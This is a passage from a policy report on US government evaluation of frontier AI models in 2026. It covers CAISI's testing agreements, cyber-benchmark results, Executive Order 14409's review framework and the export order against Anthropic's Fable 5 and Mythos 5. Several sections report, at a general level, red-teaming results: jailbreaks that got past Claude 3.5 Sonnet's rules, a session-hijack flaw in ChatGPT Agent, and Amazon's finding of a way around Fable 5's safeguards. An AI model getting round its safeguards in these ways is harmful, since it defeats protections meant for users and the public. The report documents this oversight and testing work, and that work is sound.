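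The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, a change from June 2025, when Lutnick's list gave CAISI the lead only on unclassified evaluations. Some test questions contain secrets. For example, an examiner testing whether a model can fill a particular gap in a weapon design has to start from the correct design, and cannot enter it on a company's ordinary servers. The June 2026 executive order gives the NSA a central part in the classified measurement of cyber ability.

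Neither Commerce nor the companies appear to have published the agreements, which makes their usefulness hard to judge. It isn't clear how many days of access CAISI gets, which models the agreements cover, whether a company may withhold a version it uses only in-house, or whether a company can block or edit what CAISI publishes. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, cited press reports that CAISI had removed documentation about its testing agreements with companies and asked Commerce why (Khanna 2026).

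NIST's announcement does not describe any confidentiality clause, but federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets they learn in their work. According to NIST's list of CAISI's publications, the center has also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for analyzing data without exposing it. Such software might eventually let a company prove more to an agency while showing it less, but for now companies have to trust the people who hold their models.

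### What the tests have found

By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say what counts as one evaluation, so CAISI may have tested fewer than 40 models, some of them several times. By that spring the center had published only five reports on named models, covering Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1, and three Chinese releases from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Both reports on American models date from late 2024, before the renaming.

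Before OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, the American and British institutes tested a version of it in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. For many of the exercises, they ran the model as an agent, giving it tools such as a command line and letting it work through a problem in steps.

On the American side, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges (45%), against 14 (35%) for the best of the earlier models used for comparison. Three of the 18 were cryptography problems that no other model had solved. In another set of exercises, o1 had to make a small machine-learning model better or faster. It averaged 48%, and the best comparison model 49%, on a scale where 0% is no improvement and 100% is the best a human had managed.

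So the government had evidence that o1 was somewhat better at hacking than the models already on sale, and no better at this kind of AI research. The evidence on hacking was weak, because the difference was only four challenges in 40.

The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, covered the same three areas and the strength of the model's safeguards. According to NIST, testers had the model for a limited period and gave Anthropic their findings before release. The American team tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, and most of them worked, as was common among models at the time. Anthropic could act on this finding, which is the strongest practical argument for testing before release.

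OpenAI describes working with CAISI on attacks against its biology safeguards and on the security of its products. In 2025 CAISI's researchers examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, and found two flaws that an attacker could combine to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. Their attack succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI acted much as a skilled outside security firm would, and OpenAI had good reason to cooperate.

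The most detailed recent report is on a Chinese model. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published their results on 23 July, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two tests:

- ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model gets a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, in stages that end with running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, until then the best hacker among models with public weights, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage. The most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
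- "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which an attacker has to take over in 32 steps. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 to step 11, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best models in six and seven of ten.

One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the count of full completions is weak evidence by itself. The average number of steps and the result of zero out of 41 are stronger evidence that Kimi K3 was well behind. The testers called their results preliminary and noted that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

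The report also rates models on a single scale, using a method similar to chess ratings. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves a task half the time, a model rated 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time. If the weaker model solves it 10% of the time, the stronger one would solve it about 53% of the time. CAISI can use these scores to track the gap between American and Chinese models over time. Kimi K3's score was unusually uncertain because it came from ExploitBench alone.

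The testers ran the American models with their safeguards off. They did not need to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The comparison figures for the American models are more relevant to what Washington knows about models in training, because they came from the companies' cooperation. CAISI needed no agreement with Moonshot to test Kimi K3, which anyone could already use.

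### What a tester does not see

The reporting duty and the testing agreements hardly overlap. Under the agreements, officials use the model, but they learn anything else about it only if someone tells them.

| Information | Reporting duty, until January 2025 | Testing agreements, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs planned or under way | Yes | No public term |
| Protection of the weights | Yes | No public term |
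| Large computing clusters | Yes | No |
| The company's own safety tests | Yes, for certain dangers | If the company shares them |
| Tests by government staff | No | Yes |
| Versions without safeguards | No | Often |
| Companies covered | Any above the threshold | Those that sign |
| Legal consequence of refusing | Yes | None |

Suppose a company finishes pre-training a model in March, gives it to its own researchers in May and releases it to the public in September. If CAISI gets the model in August, its staff can find out how well it hacks, and they may find flaws that the company missed. They cannot measure from the outside how many operations were used to train it or what data it learned from. Without the checkpoints from earlier in the run, they cannot tell whether a dangerous ability appeared gradually or late. They also will not know what the model did inside the company between May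 and August, or who could have copied its weights in that time.

Developers keep changing a model until release and sometimes afterwards, so the version tested before release may differ from the one customers get. The institutes were careful to write that they had tested "a version of" o1. The agreements allow them to test again after release, but by then customers already have access to the model.

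Some of the 40-odd evaluations covered unreleased models, which is the best evidence that the arrangement can give CAISI access to leading systems before release. MeriTalk reported around the same time that Anthropic had been discussing Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, with US officials. It is not public which models CAISI saw or how long before any planned release it saw them. One company might offer an early version because it wants help, while another might be slower to disclose a model it has no plans to sell. The public terms set no deadline for disclosure.

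### What a company gives up by leaving

A company that ended its agreement would face no fine, and the public terms do not give CAISI any power to delay a release. But the company would lose free testing by people with security clearances, some of whom know things about weapons that no company is allowed to know. It would also lose its main contact in the government and the chance to tell customers and the press that federal experts had examined its model.

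Companies may also stay in the testing agreements to keep on good terms with the administration. Earlier in 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". That dispute was about contracts and didn't involve CAISI, but any company considering leaving a testing agreement would have it in mind. It is hard to judge from outside how much pressure this creates, since no company is known to have left.

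Companies seem to like the arrangement, perhaps partly because a single federal tester with no power to punish them is easier to deal with than a regulator or fifty states. In June 2026, OpenAI asked policymakers to strengthen the center. The companies' goodwill also gives officials access to models with their safeguards off.

Because CAISI depends on developers for access to their models, it has a reason to avoid criticizing them. If it published a damaging report on an American model, the developer could provide its next model late or allow less time for testing. No evidence shows that this has happened. But CAISI has published no findings on an unreleased US model since 2024, and readers outside the government cannot tell whether the tests went well, went badly or stopped at the company's request.

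### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from unnamed sources, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the new executive order into effect. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results with other agencies. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials thought the order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story.

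The White House neither confirmed nor denied the pause. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the *Journal* that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" with many agencies contributing.

There is a case for withholding some results. A public report on which model is best at breaking into Chrome is useful to criminals as well as defenders, and thieves could use a table of what each model can do without its safeguards to decide which weights to steal. It is harder to see why this would apply to a summary like the one NIST published on o1, which gave scores but no instructions.

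The objections in Congress came from both parties. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role in testing but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and warn American businesses against using unsafe Chinese models. Khanna wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to complain that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the Action Plan, the center was supposed to study this and, "as appropriate", publish the results. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify, by 1 September, the pause and both directors' departures. Commerce does not appear to have published a reply.

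The pause was not complete, since the report on Kimi K3 came out six weeks after the *Journal*'s story. Perhaps officials made an exception for Chinese models, or for joint work with the British. The Kimi K3 report covers only hacking, which fits Khanna's complaint. By November the Associated Press was reporting simply that the center had stopped publishing its research.

Without reports or published agreements, everyone except the testers learns less, including members of Congress, state officials and federal agencies outside the taskforce. Outsiders also have trouble checking whether companies still hand over their models as early as they used to.

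### Who CAISI answers to

On 12 October 2026 *The Information* reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The story did not name the officials, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two to manage the center jointly about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made.

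The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who requested anonymity to protect current staff. The center legally remains part of the Commerce Department. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions, replying with a general statement that the president had set up the Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers.

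Critics told the Associated Press they feared that political staff could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought that being close to the president might bring the center more attention and money. The change is fairly well established, since the two news reports agree on its direction and one is based partly on a White House official's explanation. Neither report gives an example of anyone altering a result.

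The critics' worry is still reasonable, because CAISI has had no permanent director and published no reports since the summer. Problems of this kind are usually noticed when a permanent director with a reputation to protect objects or resigns in public, or when outsiders compare published reports with what companies release. But a finding that reaches the president's advisers in a day may do more good than one that waits at NIST for clearance, particularly if the model is a week from release.

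The center has not yet gained a larger role in the administration's plans. In July the White House introduced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding software vulnerabilities, coordinating security reviews and managing access to certain advanced models. The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reports that CAISI was not listed among the participating agencies.

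## The 2026 executive order on early government access to frontier models

Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse without CAISI, appears to stem from section 2 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 covers frontier models before their release and also gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role. It invites developers to give the government early access to models that are unusually good at hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A company that accepts lets officials examine a model for up to 30 days before the first outside customers get it, but no company has to report a training run.

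### A secret test of hacking ability

Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the system. The text published in the Federal Register puts the work in the charge of the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks. They are to consult White House advisers and the Commerce Department.

Subsection (a) directs them to build a classified process for benchmarking "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to choose a threshold. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score a model. The order defines a "covered frontier model" only as a model that passes the threshold.

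Nobody outside the process knows what the tasks are, but the public tests of Kimi K3 suggest how such a threshold could work. If the NSA used a test like ExploitBench, which contains 41 real browser flaws, it could set the threshold at complete attacks on ten of them. Kimi K3, which completed none, would fall well short, while the most capable models, which averaged 20, would meet it.

The score would also depend on how the testers ran the model. Every model failed UK AISI's simulated network attack until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens, so a benchmark with a small token budget could make a dangerous model appear safe. The order does not specify a token budget or whether testers should first switch off the model's safeguards.

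A test of ability avoids one weakness of the old reporting duty, because it can identify a model that is strong at hacking, however little computation went into training it. But it comes late, because nobody can test a model until it works. The benchmark is also narrow, so a model that could help a novice grow a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not count as covered under the order's text.

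The NSA director makes the decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Defense Department. The list does not include the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The NSA belongs to CAISI's TRAINS taskforce, so CAISI's results may still reach the director.

There are decent reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Adversaries would learn from a published threshold which abilities worry the US government, and a developer could train its model to score just below it. But a company that cannot see the threshold cannot tell whether its model is covered without asking the government.

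### Models still in development

Subsection (b) calls for officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The framework's first part lets a company ask the government whether its "model(s) under development" meet the definition. This is the only wording in section 3 that applies before a model is finished. By asking, a company would tell officials that it had a new model and suspected the model was good at hacking, even if it didn't share the model itself.

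If a company asked during pre-training, the NSA could offer only a guess based on the planned size of the run or the results of earlier models, because there would be little to test. Testing a checkpoint from midway through post-training would give a real score, though a few more weeks of training might raise it. The order sets no date by which a company should ask and does not list anything the company should supply with its question, such as a FLOP count or an account of how it protects the weights.

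Officials don't seem eager to get models early in any case. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the discussions, officials at a White House meeting on 4 August encouraged companies to share models as close to release as possible. This timing makes sense for a small group of testers, who would otherwise have to repeat their work on each new version, but it means giving up most of the early access that the phrase "under development" seemed to offer.

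### Thirty days, counted back from the first outside users

The second part of the framework would let developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to give it to "other trusted partners". The public gets a model later than these partners, so officials could see it well over a month before ordinary customers do. News reports often incorrectly describe the period as the 30 days before public release.

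The order's "up to" wording sets a maximum but no minimum, so a company that offered three days would still be within the framework. The order also doesn't define access, which could mean the weights, a version without safeguards, or an account like any customer's. Its conditions mostly protect the company, since access is subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure.

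Under the third part, companies and officials choose the trusted partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure. Section 2's examples of organizations that might benefit include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A hospital that gets access to a powerful hacking model a few weeks before criminals do might find and fix its weak points first.

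The administration abandoned an earlier version of the order in May. That version provided for voluntary sharing 14 to 90 days before release, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026), which cites The New York Times. If that second-hand account is right, the signed order cut the maximum period by two-thirds and dropped the two-week minimum.

For example, a company might train a covered model from 1 January to 1 April and let its own staff start using it two weeks later.

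| Date | Event | Days since training began |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Training starts | 0 |
| 1 April | Training ends | 90 |
| 15 April | Staff begin using the model | 104 |
| 1 June | Government access begins, if the company gives the full 30 days | 151 |
| 1 July | Trusted partners get the model | 181 |

Government access begins five months after the start of training and 47 days after the start of internal use. If the company offers only a week of access, access begins on 24 June. Under the May draft, a company that gave the full 90 days before the same date would have given officials access on 2 April, the day after training ended and 13 days before its own staff started using the model.

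A month is a reasonable period for finding vulnerabilities in government networks before a model that could exploit them goes on sale. Officials need a finished model for that, since an early one might mislead them. But a thief could have taken the weights at any time since the first checkpoint, and by June the company's engineers may have spent six weeks using the model to build its successor. Section 3 gives the government no way to find out about either unless the company chooses to disclose it.

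The window also excludes models that a developer never plans to release, because it counts back from a planned release. Anthropic had three such unreleased models on Kaplan's chart in December. The company could still have asked the NSA about them under the first part of the framework, and may have done so, but the order provides for access only to models that are due to go to trusted partners.

### What the clause against licensing does

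Subsection (c), which has drawn the most attention, provides that "nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models, including frontier models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing system, but they keep the powers that other laws give them, such as export controls. Section 5 adds that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company whose model was delayed could not sue under subsection (c).

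The administration may not have given up much by including it. According to an article in Just Security, an online law journal, the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. Courts would have blocked the attempt. Biden's order could compel companies to report because it used the Defense Production Act. Executive Order 14409 invokes no such statute, so it could do little more than invite companies to cooperate.

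### The framework that stayed private

On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete. An official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three that had commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Forlini reported that staff from Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went through the framework at the White House the next day. Nolan reported that Google also attended, though one source said that only a handful of companies were in the room for the discussion of the framework itself (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026).

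The administration has not published the framework's text. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that it had no plans to, according to three people familiar with the discussions. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official quoted on 3 August said that the White House had no obligation to broadcast everything unclassified, but did not claim that the framework was secret.

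Outsiders know about the framework only from anonymous sources, whose accounts agree on the main points. The framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. Axios reported that nobody has clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". On paper, this definition is looser than the order's threshold, which depends only on cyber ability, so officials could use it to cover a model that worried them for some other reason.

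*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download. The exemption matters little for Chinese releases, since CAISI can download those models and test them, as it did with Kimi K3. It matters more for American ones, because a developer can't take back an open-weight model after release, so a government warning could keep a dangerous version off the internet only in the weeks before. Open models were behind the best closed ones in August, which makes the problem less urgent but doesn't remove it.

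During the 30-day review, "employees would be limited from accessing models", and the models would reportedly be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who opened them. Nolan takes this to mean that the company's own staff would lose some or all use of their model while the government examined it. If so, the framework would interrupt internal use, which no other federal measure does. But the order also requires protection against insider risk while the government has a model, and the reported wording could just as well describe a rule for government employees handling a company's property. The second reading seems more likely, because losing the model for a month would badly disrupt a developer whose engineers rely on it every day.

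Several administration officials, rather than one office, will run the reviews, so it is hard to say who would keep the results or whether CAISI would see them.

It isn't clear how much of the framework was new. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) described it as one of the administration's most substantial attempts at a formal review process, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* expected it to mirror evaluations already under way. Both could be right if the framework mainly put existing practices in writing.

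### Who agreed to it, and what happened to their models

The companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan. No list of signatories is public, and the White House does not appear to have announced any agreements afterwards. "Agreed" might mean that companies signed something or only that nobody in the room objected. None of the large developers seems to have described the terms since.

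Some open-weight companies that were left out of the discussions did not know whether they could submit a model at all. They worried that customers would come to prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval, although exemption also spares open-weight companies a month's wait. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter asking the White House to publish the framework's text. More than 25 groups on the left and right signed it, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies while their competitors work without knowing the rules. The argument has merit, since a company that knows the rules can plan a release around them.

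The framework was still unpublished when CBS News checked on 10 September and when Conner wrote about it on 13 October, and there is no sign that the White House has released it since. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer bears directly on UK AISI, and US officials have separately tried to keep models from it.

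The clearest case of a delay came before the framework existed. OpenAI had intended a general launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners and said it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities beforehand. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and attributed it to a government request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reproduces both statements and cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead. The full launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

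Anthropic had more difficulty with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month because of an export order. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and it reported no problems.

No company appears to have announced a delay under the finished framework. This is weak evidence that no delays occurred, because a developer that delayed a launch by two weeks would have little reason to mention it.

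### The September commitment and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the White House and major AI companies agreed on a different kind of commitment. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Microsoft, which had attended the August meeting and has a CAISI agreement, is not among the signatories Duball names. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

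The commitment seems to be separate from the framework and, as reported, does not give the government access to a model. An auditor might learn a lot about a company's unreleased models, including who can access the weights and what staff use the models for, but it is unknown whether any of that would reach a federal official.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its two known actions are an order to disclose security incidents and a 31 December deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. Both are firmer than the September commitment, and the deadline turns a September promise into something closer to an instruction, though the task force has not cited any penalty for missing it.

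No public document appears to give the task force a role in the NSA's benchmark or the 30-day reviews. If the task force asks to see the auditors' findings, it could give officials regular information about how companies manage unreleased models, which section 3 does not provide. As of early December, there was no public sign that it had asked.

### Who checks the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, has criticized the order's design more than its purpose. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a given model meets it. Nobody outside has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. If the benchmark omits an important kind of attack, the official best placed to notice is the director, who approved the benchmark.

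Liu proposes putting an assessor between the developers and the agencies that make the decisions. The candidates are federally funded research and development centers, nonprofits that do long-term technical work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and trained staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so AI companies don't pay them. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision.

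This would help more with bias toward AI companies than with bias toward the agencies whose benchmark the centers would examine. The centers don't depend on the companies, but they do depend on the agencies, and Liu counts their working relationships with those agencies as an advantage. A center might hesitate to tell its main customer that a test was badly designed, but it would probably still catch technical errors, which may be the more common problem.

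Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which the order lacks. A regional bank currently cannot find out whether it qualifies for early access or how to apply.

The Congressional Research Service considers what the system could miss even if the NSA does its job well. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or a review might be too short to find the risk. Outsiders might not notice any of these problems, because the order requires no public count of covered models or completed reviews. The order also relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who will pay for the technical work.

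For companies that do take part, the service expects closer cooperation on security and possibly harder questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results. That would benefit the government but give companies a reason not to take part. Three days after the order, Trump signed a separate memorandum, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which has security agencies work with companies on protecting data centers. That work may give officials some of the same information.

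### The dispute over "voluntary"

In section 1 of the order, the administration argues for cooperation by attributing American leadership in AI to light regulation, accepting that advanced models raise new security problems, and promising to work with industry so that the best and most secure technology comes into use quickly. On this view, a company that trusts the government will show it more than the law could require, and Chinese rivals won't gain ground while American companies wait for licenses.

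According to NIST, Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May, before the order was issued. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, cited such agreements that month as proof that the government could test models without coercive powers. It worried that officials with the power to hold back a model would use that power to extract political concessions.

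Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this has already become possible. Conner grants that no single step created a licensing system and bases the argument on the sequence of events. The order disclaimed licensing on 2 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its launch at the government's request, and in July it waited for approval to expand it. OpenAI may have consented, but it had just seen the government act against a competitor. Conner also warns that officials could choose trusted partners for political reasons, for example by giving one party's national committee early access before an election and refusing the other's.

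Some on the right make the same claim. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology policy group, published a piece on 26 June calling the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its writer had predicted this when Trump signed the order. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan's readers to expect something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the president's strategy. Saif Khan, an adviser in the Biden administration, blamed a lack of preparation. He told Politico, in remarks that PYMNTS quotes, that without experts in place the government had ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" of approval.

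*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats the restriction on GPT-5.6 as the deciding case. After the export order, the administration might have been singling out Anthropic, with which it had been fighting since February, but a similar restriction on OpenAI made a general policy more likely. That inference is fair, though both cases fall in one month, before the framework was finished, and the second lasted less than two weeks. If the framework replaced improvised requests with a fixed review of at most 30 days, companies may now face less pressure than they did in June. The best argument for publishing the framework is that nobody outside can check this.

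Conner wants the government to keep the power to hold back a dangerous model, and proposes that Congress grant it for limited periods, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

The critics mostly argue about release, where their evidence is strongest. They have less evidence on whether a company can refuse to show the government a model. No developer is known to have refused, and since June refusing would be risky for a company about to launch a product. But the pressure comes from the government's ability to disrupt a launch, so a company that is still training a model, or has decided to keep one for its own engineers, faces much less of it.

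## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The government already had access to Fable 5 before the launch, when it helped test the model's safeguards for weeks.

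### From testing to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against hacking, to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of organizations that defend networks. In the weeks before the launch, the company's teams, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to get around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked tasks.

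It is less clear whether officials approved the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who claimed that the company had told the government the planned date, 9 June, several times and that nobody objected. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who claimed that the government had approved the launch. No official appears to have confirmed this in public. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) cites several sources who said the government had warned Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new executive order.

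On Thursday 11 June, two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn him that Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials took the warning seriously because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also called officials. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the White House asked the NSA to investigate, and the agency replied that it believed users could strip away Fable 5's guardrails.

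Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, which had already been on sale for three days, although the earliest news report described this as a failed request to "pause" the release. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. customers had lost access.

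Talks began at once and included CAISI's researchers. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for more than 100 US institutions, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to customers the next day.

### How a letter to one company works

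The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, cover software and "technology" as well as physical goods. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose.

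BIS can tell a single company by private letter that a particular export now needs a license. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a regulation normally requires. Commerce has often used them to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and public rules often follow, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that no other department had to sign off on the Anthropic letter and that no interagency review took place, S&P Global (2026) reports.

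Commerce never published the letter, so in the first days lawyers had to infer its legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes Lutnick as requiring an "individually-validated license" for any transfer of the models to any destination or to any foreign person "wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying.

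He cited two powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for that concern in the models' reported hacking abilities, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds, covering every foreign person whatever their country, unprecedented.

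### Is using a model an export?

Customers of Fable 5 receive answers to their questions, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that the government might be treating as the export. The table combines his analysis with that of the Harvard Law Review.

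| The supposed export | Whom a control would reach | Fit with existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who can open the files, and anyone abroad who gets a copy | Good, since the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who receive them | Arguable, if the answers are information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
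| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user in every country | Poor, since BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules |

Commerce needed the last of these because Lutnick's letter covered the models, not particular answers. BIS had advised industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export law, a step that would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

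Commerce's best reply is that a foreign user could extract some of the technology without seeing the weights, through distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review disputes Commerce's argument because the regulations exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software from deemed exports, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

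Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act prescribes for emerging technologies. They also asked which other models the department had evaluated against the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Commerce doesn't appear to have published a reply. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on the directive.

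### The AI Diffusion Rule

The government had tried to control model weights once before. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of advanced closed models on the export control list and capped chip exports country by country. The weight controls used the same 10^26 threshold as the old reporting duty. A developer wanting to run such a model on servers in a restricted country would have had to apply for a license before moving the weights there.

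The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, Commerce had no working category for AI models in June 2026 and had to improvise. Even if enforced, the rule would not have had the same effect as the June 2026 order, because it covered weights and would not have stopped a customer in Toronto from using Fable 5 over the internet.

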